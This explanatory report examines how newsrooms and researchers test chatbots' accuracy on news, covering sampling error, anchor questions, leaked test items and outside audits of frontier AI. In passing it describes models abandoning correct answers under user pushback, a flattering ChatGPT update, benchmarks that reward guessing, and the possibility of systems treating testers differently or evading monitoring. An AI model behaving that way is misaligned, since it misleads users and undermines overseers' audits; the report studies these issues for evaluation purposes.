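Half of NPR's questions also assumed something false, but the chatbots did far better. When asked why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled, all six rejected the premise. This is probably because the false stories in NPR's test had circulated for weeks or months, so a chatbot could find articles refuting them. No articles refuted the small mistakes that the Stanford researchers had just invented. Full Fact's trial supports this explanation, because its reporters asked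 their questions just before publishing, when there was little to find. After publication, several chatbots corrected themselves, often citing Full Fact, although some repeated the error. Grok withdrew a false quotation attributed to Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York, but then claimed that he was not the mayor.

Testers can therefore strongly influence the result without changing the chatbot. NewsGuard's *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* defends leading questions, and prompts from people who want to spread a falsehood, on the grounds that real users include both. Google told NPR that such queries are rare. Both can be right, so audits should report results separately for each type of prompt. In NewsGuard's regular monitor, which mixes neutral, leading and malicious prompts, 11 chatbots repeated false claims more than 28% of the time in January 2026.

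A test that asks only one question also misses how a chatbot responds when the user argues back. IBTimes UK's *All 15 AI Models Eventually Agreed with False Climate Claims* (2026) covers research backed by UNESCO and University College London in which all 15 models gave up accurate answers about the climate after users challenged them. A test that ended with the first reply would have counted those answers as correct.

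### Marking and access

Multiple-choice questions are quick to mark, but they are easier to answer than open questions. With five options, a blind guess is right a fifth of the time, and the options may help a chatbot work out what to look for. On one day in April, the Stanford researchers asked the same questions with and without options. Accuracy was 86.9% with options and between 70.2% and 71.1% without, so removing them more than doubled the error rate, from 13% to nearly 30%.

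Automatic marking can also penalise good answers. In about 9% of the errors in the main test, the chatbot had found the right information but answered in a form the program could not score. In other cases, the BBC wrote "more than 34%" and the official answer was "34%". A human marker would probably have been more forgiving.

Three AI judges marked the free answers in the Stanford test and agreed unanimously on 94.7% of them. They therefore applied the standard consistently, but all three could make the same mistakes, and the researchers had not yet compared them with human markers. Forum AI did compare its AI judges with human experts, and adjusted the judges until they agreed with the experts 86% of the time. The other 14% matters a lot if it consists mostly of good answers that the judges failed. This is unlikely for factual accuracy, because judges who wrongly failed 14% of accurate answers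 would have given ChatGPT an error rate higher than the 9% they reported. Disagreements may be more common on bias, where the experts differ among themselves. Forum AI's *We're Teaching AI to Think Like World-Class Experts* acknowledges that reasonable experts can apply the same criteria in good faith and reach different conclusions.

The companies objected mainly to how Full Fact had accessed their chatbots. OpenAI pointed out that the programming interface differs from the ordinary ChatGPT, and that Full Fact had supplied links to social media posts instead of the pictures. Google said that the Gemini models were out of date, and that its website "consistently debunked" the same claims when the company tried them. OpenAI's two points are fair. Google's retest is weaker evidence because Google ran it after Full Fact had contacted the company, when the chatbot could have found Full Fact's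 published articles.

Testers can bring the interface closer to the public product by switching web search on, as the Stanford group did. When the group switched it off, accuracy on American and Canadian news fell by 31 to 46 percentage points. Even with search on, the interface's hidden instructions may differ from the app's.

### The rankings change as well

The audits must differ in more than strictness, because they rank the chatbots in different orders. Grok came second of six in the Stanford test and last of four for factual accuracy in Forum AI's, where 43% of its answers had an error. ChatGPT was the most accurate in Forum AI's test, but its GPT-5 model came fifth in Stanford's. Full Fact's list, with 26 wrong answers from Grok and nine from ChatGPT, looks more like Forum AI's ranking, assuming that Full Fact asked both about the same claims.

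Some of the difference may be real change, since Forum AI tested a later ChatGPT model, GPT-5.5. The multiple-choice format is probably not the cause, because the Stanford ranking stayed the same when the researchers removed the options. Using the BBC as the only source may have helped Grok, which cited the BBC in 28.5% of its answers, compared with 0.2% for GPT-5 and none for Claude. The BBC forbids many AI companies from collecting its articles, and the researchers suggest that Grok may follow such restrictions less strictly. A pool of many publishers could spread its questions over outlets with different policies, which would reduce such advantages.

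### Common definitions or different designs

The confusion is a good argument for common definitions. A regulator cannot use "90% flawed" and "95% correct" together, and a company can quote whichever audit suits it. No one can tell from these tests whether chatbots improved between February and August 2026, because both the method and the chatbots changed each time.

But a single design would have missed a lot. The Stanford test could not have shown that a chatbot leaned towards one party, because its questions covered only specific facts. NPR asked its questions in English, so it could not have found the Hindi gap. Neither test included the fake pictures that caused so much trouble in Full Fact's test. *Three separate audits, three research teams, one common failure* (Jordaan, 2026) describes further studies in which chatbots got the facts right but failed on context and judgement, especially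 when the questioning was gradual or sympathetic. A mistake in a shared test can also mislead everyone who relies on it.

Companies might also train their models for the test. CJR's *Journalists Need Their Own Benchmark Tests for AI Tools* (2025) discusses OpenAI research which found that common tests reward a model for guessing instead of admitting uncertainty, so companies aiming for high scores encourage overconfident answers. If every newsroom used the same five-option test, a company could raise its score by encouraging its model to guess.

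Testers can agree on what counts as a factual error without asking the same questions, so the two aims conflict less than they seem to. A pool could require its members to report factual errors, bad sources, bias and refusals separately, along with the number of questions, the share with false premises and how they accessed the chatbot. This would take little extra work, and it would have prevented most of the confusion over Forum AI's 90% figure. Members could then share a smaller set of core questions and add their own tests.

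Publishing the answers would help even more. The Stanford group released its questions, code and results, so anyone who prefers a stricter rule can mark the answers again. Anthropic responded to Forum AI's audit by asking to review the underlying data. If both sets of answers were public, a third group could mark samples from each under the same rule and measure how much of the difference between 90% right and 90% flawed comes from the marking.

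## Repeating a test often enough to see change

NewsGuard has come closest to a continuous series of tests among the groups that test chatbots on the news. It has tested leading chatbots on false news stories since July 2024, and calls its monitor the only recurring audit of how they handle provably false claims about breaking news, elections and international conflicts. But the results vary so much from month to month that it is hard to tell how much the chatbots themselves have changed.

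### NewsGuard's monitor

For each round, NewsGuard picks ten false claims from its catalogue of those spreading online. It writes a neutral, a leading and a malicious prompt about each, so every chatbot gets 30 prompts. The malicious prompts sometimes include instructions for getting round the chatbot's safeguards. Analysts mark each answer as a debunk, a non-response or misinformation, and the "fail rate" is the share of answers marked as non-responses or misinformation.

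In June 2025, according to NewsGuard, 94 of the 330 answers from 11 chatbots repeated a false claim and 38 were non-responses, which together give a fail rate of 40%. The table shows this round and some others.

| Round | Repeated the false claim | Non-response | Fail rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 (launch) | 30% | 29% | 59% |
| August 2024 | 18% | 31% | 49% |
| June 2025 | 28% | 12% | 40% |
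| July 2025 | 20% | 5% | 25% |
| August 2025 | 35% | 0% | 35% |
| January 2026 | over 28% | not on public page | not on public page |

The August 2025 figures appeared in NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025). The title is accurate, since the share of answers repeating a false claim rose from 18% to 35%. But the fail rate, which also counts non-responses, fell from 49% to 35% over the same year because the chatbots had stopped declining to answer. Excluding non-responses, the share of answers repeating a false claim rose from 26% to 35%.

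The choice of month matters even more. MediaPost's *NewsGuard Launches Monitor To Measure AI-Powered Misinformation* reports 90 false answers and 88 non-responses out of 300 in the launch round. By July 2025, the share of false answers had fallen from 30% to 20%. An anniversary report published one month earlier could have shown a one-third drop in falsehoods.

For the first year NewsGuard published only averages, arguing that the problem affected the whole industry and that naming the worst chatbot would distract from it. In *May 2025 — AI Misinformation Monitor of Leading AI Chatbots* (2025), it offered the names to people who worked at AI companies, and in September 2025 it named the chatbots publicly. NewsGuard (2025) explained that it had kept the results anonymous to encourage the companies to cooperate, but that the stakes had grown too high and a year of audits had made the data on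 each company "robust enough to draw conclusions".

According to Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation*, Inflection's chatbot Pi did worst in August 2025, with false claims in 57% of its answers, followed by Perplexity with 47%. Gemini's rate had risen from 7% to 17% in a year, while Claude's had not changed. NewsGuard asked all ten companies for comment and none responded.

By January 2026 the monitor had become quarterly, and NewsGuard published that round's result in its *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026). The public page for the May round lists the same 11 chatbots and again ten false claims, but it gives no overall rate, and readers have to fill in a form to get the full report. The public pages therefore don't show whether the chatbots did better or worse than in January.

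Testing less often can make each measurement more precise if the testers use the time saved to ask more questions. NewsGuard now tests less often but still uses ten claims per round, so it has fewer measurements, each as uncertain as before.

### How much of the movement is chance?

Any test uses a sample of the questions that people could ask, so its result has a margin of error. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) sets out the standard calculations for language models. If a share p of n independent answers fails, the 95% margin is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). For a chatbot with 30 answers and a failure rate of 35%, the margin is about ±17 percentage points, so its failure rate over a very large number of similar questions could plausibly be from 18% to 52%.

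Gemini's rise from 7% to 17% is therefore weak evidence that it got worse, since it gave five false answers out of 30 instead of two. Perplexity's change is far too large to be chance. Perplexity debunked every claim in August 2024, according to The Decoder, and a year later it repeated false claims in 14 of its 30 answers.

Even a margin of ±17 points is too narrow, because the 30 answers are not independent. A chatbot that repeats a false claim when asked a neutral question will probably also repeat it when the question assumes the claim is true. Statisticians allow for this with the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of answers about each claim and ρ is the correlation between them. With three prompts per claim and an assumed correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 2 × 0.5 = 2. The 30 answers then give only as much information as 15 independent ones, and the margin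 grows to about ±24 points.

NewsGuard could get the margin of error back to ±17 percentage points with the same number of answers by testing 30 claims with one prompt each. It could still compare the three kinds of prompt by using each kind for ten claims, but its analysts would have to research three times as many falsehoods.

Translating questions creates the same problem. Miller found that the correct margin of error for a mathematics test of 250 problems, each in ten languages, was nearly twice as wide as the simple formula gives. For a reading test with many questions about each passage, it was three times as wide. Broadcasters that together translate 30 questions into 14 languages learn a lot about languages, but they still have only 30 independent questions rather than 420.

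Clustering also affects NewsGuard's overall rate, because every chatbot gets the same ten claims. The fail rate fell by 15 points between June and July 2025. If all 330 answers in each round were independent, the margin of error on that difference would be about ±7 points and the fall would clearly be real. But each claim accounts for 33 answers. If the average correlation among them is 0.1, the margin is over ±14 points, and at 0.2 it is ±19. Adding more chatbots would barely narrow the margin, because each round would still use the same ten claims for every chatbot.

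One claim from June shows how a single story can affect a month's results. During the war between Israel and Iran, social media posts said that flight-tracking data showed a Chinese military cargo plane secretly flying to Iran. Britain's *Telegraph* and other established outlets repeated the claim, although the planes had never entered Iranian airspace. When NewsGuard asked about it six days after it appeared, six of the 11 chatbots presented it as fact. NewsGuard's *July 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor* (2025) acknowledges that July's lower fail rate may reflect a month with fewer fast-moving stories of this kind.

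Rankings need still more caution because they involve many comparisons. Ten chatbots make 45 pairs, and even if all ten were equally good, about two pairs would differ "significantly" by chance at the usual 5% level. In *evalci*, Chandrahas (2026) corrected for this in a published ranking of nine language models and found that three of the eight gaps between neighbours were too small to separate the models, although the test had 14,042 questions. Chandrahas had only the overall scores, and comparing the models question by question might have separated more of them. Even so, a test with 30 prompts can identify only the very best and worst chatbots, and gives little information about the order of those in the middle.

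### Anchor questions and new questions

A series needs some anchor questions, which testers repeat in every round. Testers write rotating questions for the current round and later replace them. If the failure rate falls by 15 points on rotating questions but stays the same on anchors, that month's news was probably easier. If it falls on both, the chatbots have probably improved.

NewsGuard replaces its claims every round, which keeps the test close to what people are seeing online but leaves no repeated claims to compare between rounds. The subject can also change completely. In May 2025 NewsGuard tested claims from the Pravda network, a group of Russian propaganda websites, and found a fail rate of 24%. June's claims were about Iran, and nobody knows how the chatbots would have done on them in May.

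Anchors also make it possible to see smaller changes. Suppose a pool wants to detect a fall in the failure rate from 45% to 40%. It accepts a 5% risk of announcing a change in either direction when there is none, and wants an 80% chance of noticing a real fall of this size. With new questions each time, the number of independent answers it needs in each round is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.45 × 0.55 + 0.40 × 0.60) / 0.05² ≈ 1,530.

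If both rounds use the same questions, testers can compare the two marks for each question. A hard question is hard both times, so much of the variation in difficulty cancels out. The pool needs only about 765 answers per round if the marks in the two rounds have a correlation of 0.5, and about 1,220 if the correlation is 0.2. These numbers are for one chatbot or one overall average, so following four chatbots separately takes four times as many answers. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) extends this kind of comparison from two models to several that answer the same questions.

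Asking each question more than once also helps, because a chatbot may answer differently each time. In one of Miller's examples, using two answers per question instead of one reduces the variance by a third, and using four reduces it by half. More answers can't reduce it by more than two thirds, because the rest comes from the choice of questions. Testers who only want to measure change on a fixed set of anchors don't have that variance, so repeated answers help them more.

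But a pool that used only anchor questions would measure only how chatbots handle those questions, and some questions get easier over time. After Full Fact published its article on a fake picture of a damaged Ryanair window, every chatbot that had accepted the picture gave a corrected answer. If that picture were an anchor, the failure rate would fall between rounds even if the companies had not changed their chatbots, because the answer would now be on the web.

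Anchor questions should therefore have fairly stable answers and available sources, such as how a country elects its president. For new falsehoods, testers can ask about each claim at the same age, for example six days after it first appears. They can also keep each rotating question for three rounds and replace a third of the set each time, so that consecutive rounds share two thirds of their questions. Labour force surveys similarly keep some of the same households from one survey to the next.

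### What to record with each answer

NewsGuard warns that anyone who repeats its audit weeks later will probably get different answers. New fact-checks may have appeared, or the chatbot's developer may have updated it. The user's location, language, subscription and earlier conversations can also affect the result. Unless testers record these factors, they can't tell which one caused a change.

Language alone can make a large difference to a chatbot's fail rate. In *AI Misinformation Monitor*, Sadeghi, Labbe and colleagues (2025) tested ten chatbots in seven languages for NewsGuard and found fail rates of over 50% in Russian and Chinese.

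The product version is harder to record than the date or the place, because companies don't always reveal it. NewsGuard's lists for 2026 give a version number for ChatGPT but for none of the other ten chatbots. In the broadcasters' test, the free versions of Copilot and Perplexity did not let users choose a model, so the EBU could record only that it had used the default. Full Fact tested three Gemini models because it could not tell which one people were using in the app. It did not specify a model for ChatGPT or Grok, which makes those results harder to repeat.

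Testers can at least save the full answer with its links, the exact time, the country, the language, the type of account, and any model name on the screen. They can also ask a small set of anchor questions every day and look for sudden jumps. In April 2025, ChatGPT was excessively flattering for about five days. A test run on one day a month has only a one-in-six chance of falling within a five-day fault, and a test run on one day a quarter has about a one-in-18 chance. Daily anchor questions would probably not reveal what had gone wrong, but the pool could use them to decide when to run a larger test.

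### Questions that leak

Anchors lose their value if companies prepare for them. A company could train its model on the answers, but it may not need to, because a chatbot with web search can find a published list of test questions and the article that answers them.

NewsGuard's *Monthly AI False Claims Monitor* says that AI companies, including those NewsGuard tests, can license its catalogue of false claims, and that testing with these claims has cut failures by two thirds or more. Users benefit if a chatbot stops repeating those claims. But if NewsGuard's test draws on the same catalogue, a licensee's score may overstate how well its chatbot handles other falsehoods.

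Keeping some questions secret is a partial solution. Google keeps a private set of questions in a benchmark for factual accuracy to stop developers from tuning their models to the test, according to Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy*. An outside testing pool, however, cannot hide its questions from the companies, because it has to send them to the companies' own servers. If 22 newsrooms send the same 30 questions every month, the company can easily find them in its logs.

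The pool should expect every anchor question to leak eventually. It can check for leaks by writing a new question of similar difficulty for each old one. If a chatbot fails 10% of the old anchors but 30% of their new counterparts, it has probably benefited from a leak, and the pool should retire the old anchors. It can then publish the retired questions with all the answers and marks, so that outsiders can check the work without spoiling the next round. New anchors need to run alongside the old ones for at least one round before replacing them, or the series will have a gap.

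### Fact-checkers who repeated a test

A consortium led by fact-checkers has already run the same protocol twice on several companies' products, although it studied social media, not chatbots. Science Feedback, a non-profit that asks scientists to review claims in the media, leads the project, SIMODS. Its partners include the fact-checkers Newtral, Demagog SK and Pravda (a Polish organisation unconnected with the Russian network). Science Feedback's *Measuring the State of Online Disinformation in Europe* (2025) gives the results of the first round, from spring 2025, and its *Second Measurement of the State of Online Disinformation in Europe* (2026) gives those of the second, from October 2025.

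The team searched Facebook, Instagram, LinkedIn, TikTok, X and YouTube for about 100 keywords in each of four languages. The keywords covered the war in Ukraine, climate change, health, migration and national politics. It then drew 500 relevant posts from the results for each platform in each of France, Poland, Slovakia and Spain, or 12,000 in all. A post with a million views was 100 times more likely to enter the sample than one with 10,000, so the sample reflects what people see.

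In each country, one fact-checker labelled every post, and another labelled a random fifth of them without seeing the first person's labels. They agreed on 85% of the posts they both labelled. Many of the disagreements were about whether a post was credible or unverifiable. These don't affect the main result, because neither label counts as misinformation.

The published margins of error allow for these disagreements as well as for sample size. In Slovakia, for example, the first fact-checker labelled 68 posts as abusive, and the final label was different for 12 of them. The team had a computer redraw the sample 1,000 times, changing labels at the same rates as the fact-checkers had, and took the margin from the spread of the results. A pool of newsrooms could do the same for each country if a second journalist also marked a fifth of the answers.

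On TikTok, the share of misleading posts rose from about 20% to 25% (range 22.6% to 27.5%). On YouTube, it rose from about 8.5% to 12%. If the first round had similar margins, both rises are larger than chance would explain. The other four platforms hardly changed.

To keep the two rounds comparable, the team used the same language model and instructions to remove irrelevant posts in both, although newer models were available by the second. But it replaced one measure with a new one on AI-generated misinformation, much like a rotating question asked alongside fixed anchor questions.

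Science Feedback could not control everything that changed between rounds. YouTube gave the team access to its programming interface in time for the second round, and the team also used TikTok's, so part of the rise on these two platforms may come from a different way of collecting posts. Science Feedback argues that the similar results in both rounds confirm its method is sound. They do suggest that the method is reliable, but comparing the rounds would not reveal an error that both share. For example, half of the keywords were ambiguous or typical of misinformation, which could raise the estimates equally each time.

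After two rounds in an 18-month project, Science Feedback called on funders to support a permanent monitoring panel. For chatbots, marking the answers would probably be the largest cost of such a panel.

### The hours of marking

Journalists marked 3,062 answers in the EBU and BBC study. Some answers took them several hours, but if the average were 30 minutes, a round of that size would take about 1,530 hours, and monthly rounds would take about 18,400 hours a year. If a full-time journalist works 1,650 hours a year, monthly rounds would need about 11 full-time journalists, or one half-time journalist at each of the 22 broadcasters. Quarterly rounds would need fewer than four full-time journalists in total.

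These figures leave out translation, asking the questions and checking the data. Having a second journalist mark a fifth of the answers would add about two posts to the monthly scheme. If answers took an average of an hour to mark, each broadcaster would need to supply a whole post.

A large broadcaster can afford half a post, but that is a lot of staff time for a test that may show no change in most months. NewsGuard's rounds of 330 answers would take much less time, 165 hours at the same speed, but they give the wide margins described above.

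### Automated grading

Programs can mark far more answers than people can. Forum AI's 12,542 answers would have taken journalists more than 6,000 hours to mark at 30 minutes each. But a program can make mistakes that nobody notices, so human markers need to check its marking in every round.

The program can mark answers more easily if it has a trusted document to check them against. *Healthy LLMs?* (2025) tests 24 language models on official British public health guidance and links each question to the passage it came from. An AI judge compares each answer with that passage, so it does not have to rely on what it learned in training. News organisations could do the same with their own articles and fact-checks, provided they update the reference whenever the story changes.

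People can also correct the program's result by marking a sample of the answers themselves. Suppose a program marks 3,000 answers and fails 40% of them. Journalists then mark a random 300 without seeing the program's marks. They find faults in 100 of the 120 answers the program failed and nine of the 180 it passed. The corrected failure rate is 0.40 × 100/120 + 0.60 × 9/180, or about 36%.

If the answers are independent, the margin is about ±3.6 points, compared with ±5.4 from the journalists' 300 marks alone. Without the program, they would have to mark about 700 answers to match that margin. Marking 300 answers takes 150 hours, so monthly rounds would need slightly more than one full-time post, instead of 11. The journalists should choose some of the 300 from each language and each chatbot, because a program that works well in English may be much worse in Georgian.

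The program can change too. If the pool switches to a newer, stricter AI judge, every chatbot will seem to get worse on the same day. The pool can keep the old judge, as SIMODS did with its filter, but only while the company that makes it still offers it. When the pool has to switch, it should have both judges mark the same saved answers and publish the difference. People's standards can shift as well, so it is worth mixing some answers from earlier rounds into each new batch without telling the journalists which ones.

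## Outside tests, inside audits and the laws that require them

The news tests covered so far were all outside tests. Better marking can help them measure more precisely how often a chatbot goes wrong, but only the company has the information needed to find out why it goes wrong or how many people received the wrong answer.

### What outsiders can and cannot see

A single saved answer proves that a chatbot can make a particular mistake. With enough answers, testers can also estimate how often it fails on their questions, compare it with its rivals and track how its performance changes over time. When they use the public product, they test its hidden instructions, web search and filters together, without needing to know how they interact.

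Researchers who look for dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to help with a cyberattack, see less value in this method. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that filters on the public product can hide what the underlying model can do. Limits on the number of questions may also leave testers with too few answers for reliable statistics. The filters are no problem for a newsroom, which wants to know what readers get, but the limits on questions affect all testers.

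Outsiders cannot tell how many people a fault reaches, because only the company has logs of what people ask. In the EBU study, not counting sourcing problems, 9% of answers to the World Cup question had a significant issue, compared with 48% for the trade war question. If real news questions were split evenly between these two levels of difficulty, about 29% of answers would have such an issue, but if nine in ten were as easy as the World Cup question, about 13% would.

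Outsiders also see only the versions a company offers them. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) lists many others, including previews for partners, models adapted for a single customer, and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product. Outsiders can't see how secure the system is either, since hackers could steal people's conversations without changing the chatbot's answers.

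Outsiders also cannot know which faults the company has already noticed. The public learned that OpenAI's expert testers had doubts about the flattering version of ChatGPT only because OpenAI chose to publish those doubts.

### Permission to test

Even the public product is not fully open to testers. Companies' terms of service commonly forbid using a program to collect answers from the website or app. Testers who obey have to enter their questions by hand or pay for the programming interface, whose answers may differ from the app's.

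The 22 broadcasters used the products themselves. If entering a question and saving the answer takes two minutes, their 2,760 core questions would have taken 92 hours, which is manageable for an occasional study. Putting 20 anchor questions to four chatbots every day would take nearly 1,000 hours a year, not counting the time to mark the answers.

A company that objects to a test can suspend the tester's account or, in principle, sue. Suspension may be the more practical worry for a continuous test, because it leaves a gap in the results. Prompts that look like abuse carry the greatest risk, because a company cannot easily tell malicious test prompts, such as NewsGuard's, from a real attempt to get round its safeguards.

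Researchers have therefore asked for "safe harbors", promises in law or in a company's own terms not to punish people who test in good faith. Many speakers at a workshop in October 2024 agreed that testers needed more legal and technical protection, according to Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, one of the organisers. Nicholas Carlini, then a researcher at Google DeepMind, compared AI with penetration testing, in which a company hires people to break into its systems. Penetration testers have rules about whom to tell about a flaw and when, but for flaws in AI, Carlini did little more than write a paper and post it online.

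Brundage and colleagues would protect only testers who follow established good practice, and would take care not to leave a gap in liability for harm. A pool with published rules could meet the good-practice condition fairly easily. A freelance reporter who notices something odd and tries 50 variations of a question in an evening would have more difficulty, although such reporters may be the first to find a new fault.

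The workshop also discussed coordinated disclosure, in which testers follow an agreed procedure for reporting a flaw. In software security, they usually tell the company first so that it can fix the flaw before criminals learn of it. This procedure needs some adapting for news, because a company that hears about one wrong answer on an election could correct that answer and leave the weakness that produced it. A pool would do better to finish collecting answers, including any repeats, before it contacts the companies.

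### Could a company recognise the testers?

A company could also let a test go ahead but give the testers better answers than everyone else. In 2015 Volkswagen admitted doing something similar with its diesel cars, whose software detected official emissions tests and reduced pollution during them.

No chatbot company is publicly known to have done this to a news test, but it would not be difficult. In the broadcasters' study, 22 newsrooms asked the same questions within 18 days, each with the prefix naming the broadcaster. A company that spotted the pattern could send those questions to a stronger model or let the chatbot search the web for longer.

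A pool can check for special treatment by having volunteers ask some of the questions from their own accounts, without the prefix or anything else that identifies the test. Newsrooms would ask questions with the same wording from their accounts, and the pool would randomly assign the questions to the two groups. If the failure rate were 35% for newsrooms and 45% for volunteers, the pool would need about 370 independent answers per group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm.

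The volunteers would have to switch off the chatbot's memory of their earlier conversations, or those conversations could explain a difference between the groups. The pool would also need many accounts, because companies try out new versions on a small share of users, as OpenAI did before the April 2025 update. With only two or three accounts in each group, one could be in such a trial by chance and make the groups look different.

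Inside auditors have stronger protection. Brundage and colleagues want them to work in secure environments where the company cannot watch the tests, and companies to promise not to read, keep or train on the questions without the auditor's consent. Auditors would also compare statistical signatures of the model they tested with those of the deployed one. This could show whether the company gave testers a special version, if the auditors sample the public product through accounts the company does not recognise.

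### Four levels of assurance

Miles Brundage, who spent seven years at OpenAI, published the auditing paper with a large group of researchers in January 2026. He launched the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) the same day. AVERI is a think tank that promotes audits and works on standards for them but does not intend to conduct any, according to *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (Kahn, 2026).

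In the paper's definition, outside auditors use deep access to non-public information to verify a company's claims about safety and security and judge its practices against relevant standards. They examine the whole company because an accurate finding about one system can mislead people about the others. For example, an audit of Grok's underlying model could have been entirely accurate and still have missed how new hidden instructions affected the chatbot on X.

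Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels to show how far readers can rely on an audit. The costs below are their rough estimates.

| Level | Time and access | What auditors can detect | What they can still miss | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months; programming interface, several versions of the system, some internal information | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Gaps between documents and practice; deliberate concealment | $300,000–600,000 |
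| 2, moderate | Months; part of the model's inner workings, internal records, staff interviews | Careless safety work; a company's selective use of favourable results | Problems in areas they did not sample; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| 3, high | Several years; full access to models and authority to examine anything | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
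| 4, very high | Continuous; unannounced inspections, checks on hardware, several separate teams | Deliberate deception, even on a fairly small scale | Methods of evasion that no one has foreseen | Several million dollars a year |

They recommend level 1 as a minimum for frontier AI, meaning general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best, and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. Level 1 audits already existed when they wrote. They count one by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, among the first. METR reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk that the company's models might commit sabotage. They expected level 2 to be feasible by mid-2026, but levels 3 and 4 still needed research.

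The levels allow different conclusions. At level 1, an auditor might report that three weeks of testing produced no evidence that one system could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. At level 2, the auditor might confirm that the company's own test results were reproducible and that it followed its procedure for deciding on a release. Neither statement means that the company is safe, and at both levels the auditor assumes that the company is not actively deceiving anyone.

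An inside audit could have missed the fault in the April 2025 ChatGPT update, which users noticed within days. A level 1 audit using standard tests would probably have passed the update, as OpenAI's own evaluations did. Level 2 auditors would have interviewed staff and might have heard about the expert testers' doubts, but they might also have confirmed that OpenAI had followed its release procedure, which included no test for flattery. Unless the audit was already under way, OpenAI would have withdrawn the update long before the auditors finished.

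Brundage and colleagues propose to deal with the timing problem by checking different things at different intervals. Auditors would examine slow-changing matters such as governance once or twice a year and review major releases and incidents as they happen, while software would monitor the chatbot's behaviour and settings continuously. An audit's conclusion would lapse when something it depended on changed. If a chatbot's hidden instructions can change twice in a week, auditors would first have to decide which changes are important enough to make a conclusion lapse, and Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that there is no agreement on this yet.

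The audits would cover four areas of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, information security, and social effects such as emotional dependence on a chatbot. To check for gaps, the researchers went through the 300 latest entries in the AI Incident Database, a public list of harms involving AI. They considered some cases too minor to include, such as a book on machine learning with invented citations.

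Journalists testing chatbots look for that kind of fault all the time. Some news answers would still be within an audit's scope, since the paper mentions false medical information as a harmful failure and large-scale disinformation as a form of misuse. An auditor would be concerned about a chatbot that helped a propagandist write hundreds of fake articles, but probably not about one that gave a reader the wrong election date.

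### Who decides what the auditor sees?

Charnock and colleagues sort the access given to evaluators of dangerous capabilities into three levels. At the lowest, evaluators can question the model and read its answers, but receive little information about it. At the middle level, they also see some of its internal workings, such as the probability it gives to each possible next word, and receive substantial information about how it was built and tested. At the highest, they have full access and can retrain the model.

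A lack of time limits what evaluators can do. Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Companies have some reason to be cautious. Outsiders who see the word probabilities may be able to work out a model's size and design, and staff have to take time from other work to supervise them. Charnock and colleagues think companies can probably manage these risks with methods from other industries, such as temporary accounts, confidentiality agreements and on-site reading rooms.

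A newsroom would have little use for word probabilities. It would gain more from continued access to a model after the company has replaced it, which the researchers also recommend. Testers could then repeat an old experiment on the same model instead of relying on saved answers.

The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, leaves more to the companies. In its account of current practice, developers bring in outsiders when and as deeply as they expect to be most useful, and give them only the information they need. The outsiders may check the company's own tests, try different methods, or supply expertise that the company lacks. The Forum also accepts that a company's own staff can do some open-ended assessments if they are independent enough of the team that did the original tests. But Brundage and colleagues consider internal auditors too dependent on the company to provide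 credible assurance by themselves.

Practical considerations support the Forum's position, since few organisations can do this work rigorously and securely, and some tests depend on confidential technology that a company cannot safely share. But a company that decides the scope can leave out an awkward subject, and readers of a favourable report may not notice. Brundage and colleagues would let auditors choose their own methods and widen the scope when they find a problem. If a company refused access without good reason, the auditors would draw an unfavourable conclusion. This would give companies a reason to cooperate, at least if customers or regulators pay attention to the result.

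Fathom, an American non-profit that helps fund AVERI, proposes that governments authorise private bodies, called independent verification organisations, to check AI systems. Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* describes the evaluation field as growing but still young, and not yet the infrastructure that trust in AI requires. A government could in theory ask verification organisations to check accuracy on the news. News organisations would have good reason to be wary, because the government would have a say in what counts as an accurate answer about its own conduct.

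### What companies have agreed or are obliged to do

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, whose AI business makes Grok, have until 31 December 2026 to hire an outside auditor to "monitor model safety". They agreed to this with the American government on 3 December, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, which carries a Reuters report. The companies also promised internal controls on alignment, meaning whether models behave as intended, and on models getting into computer systems in unexpected ways.

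The promises are voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing, as *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) points out. The dates implement an accord that the companies signed at the White House in September. President Trump called it "morally binding", but the government announced no means of enforcing it, according to *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball).

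The accord also doesn't specify who may act as an auditor. *Schellman CEO* (Desai, 2026) describes a firm that helped design a developer's safeguards, then agrees to a narrow test of them and reports favourably. The accord doesn't rule this out, so two companies could both keep their promise even if one had a far more demanding audit. Desai's firm sells accredited AI assurance and would probably benefit from stricter requirements, but customers would still need to know what each auditor had examined.

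Only two of the four chatbots in the broadcasters' test, ChatGPT and Gemini, come from companies that made these promises. Microsoft, which makes Copilot, and Perplexity are not on the list.

An Illinois law signed in July 2026, SB 315, requires independent audits of large frontier developers every year from 2028. The law firm Morrison Foerster described it that month as the first state law to require such audits. SB 315 resembles laws in California and New York that require developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, so its audits will probably concern how companies manage severe risks. Brundage and colleagues compared the California and New York laws with their own four areas of risk and found that the laws covered misuse and unintended behaviour only in part, and social effects not at all.

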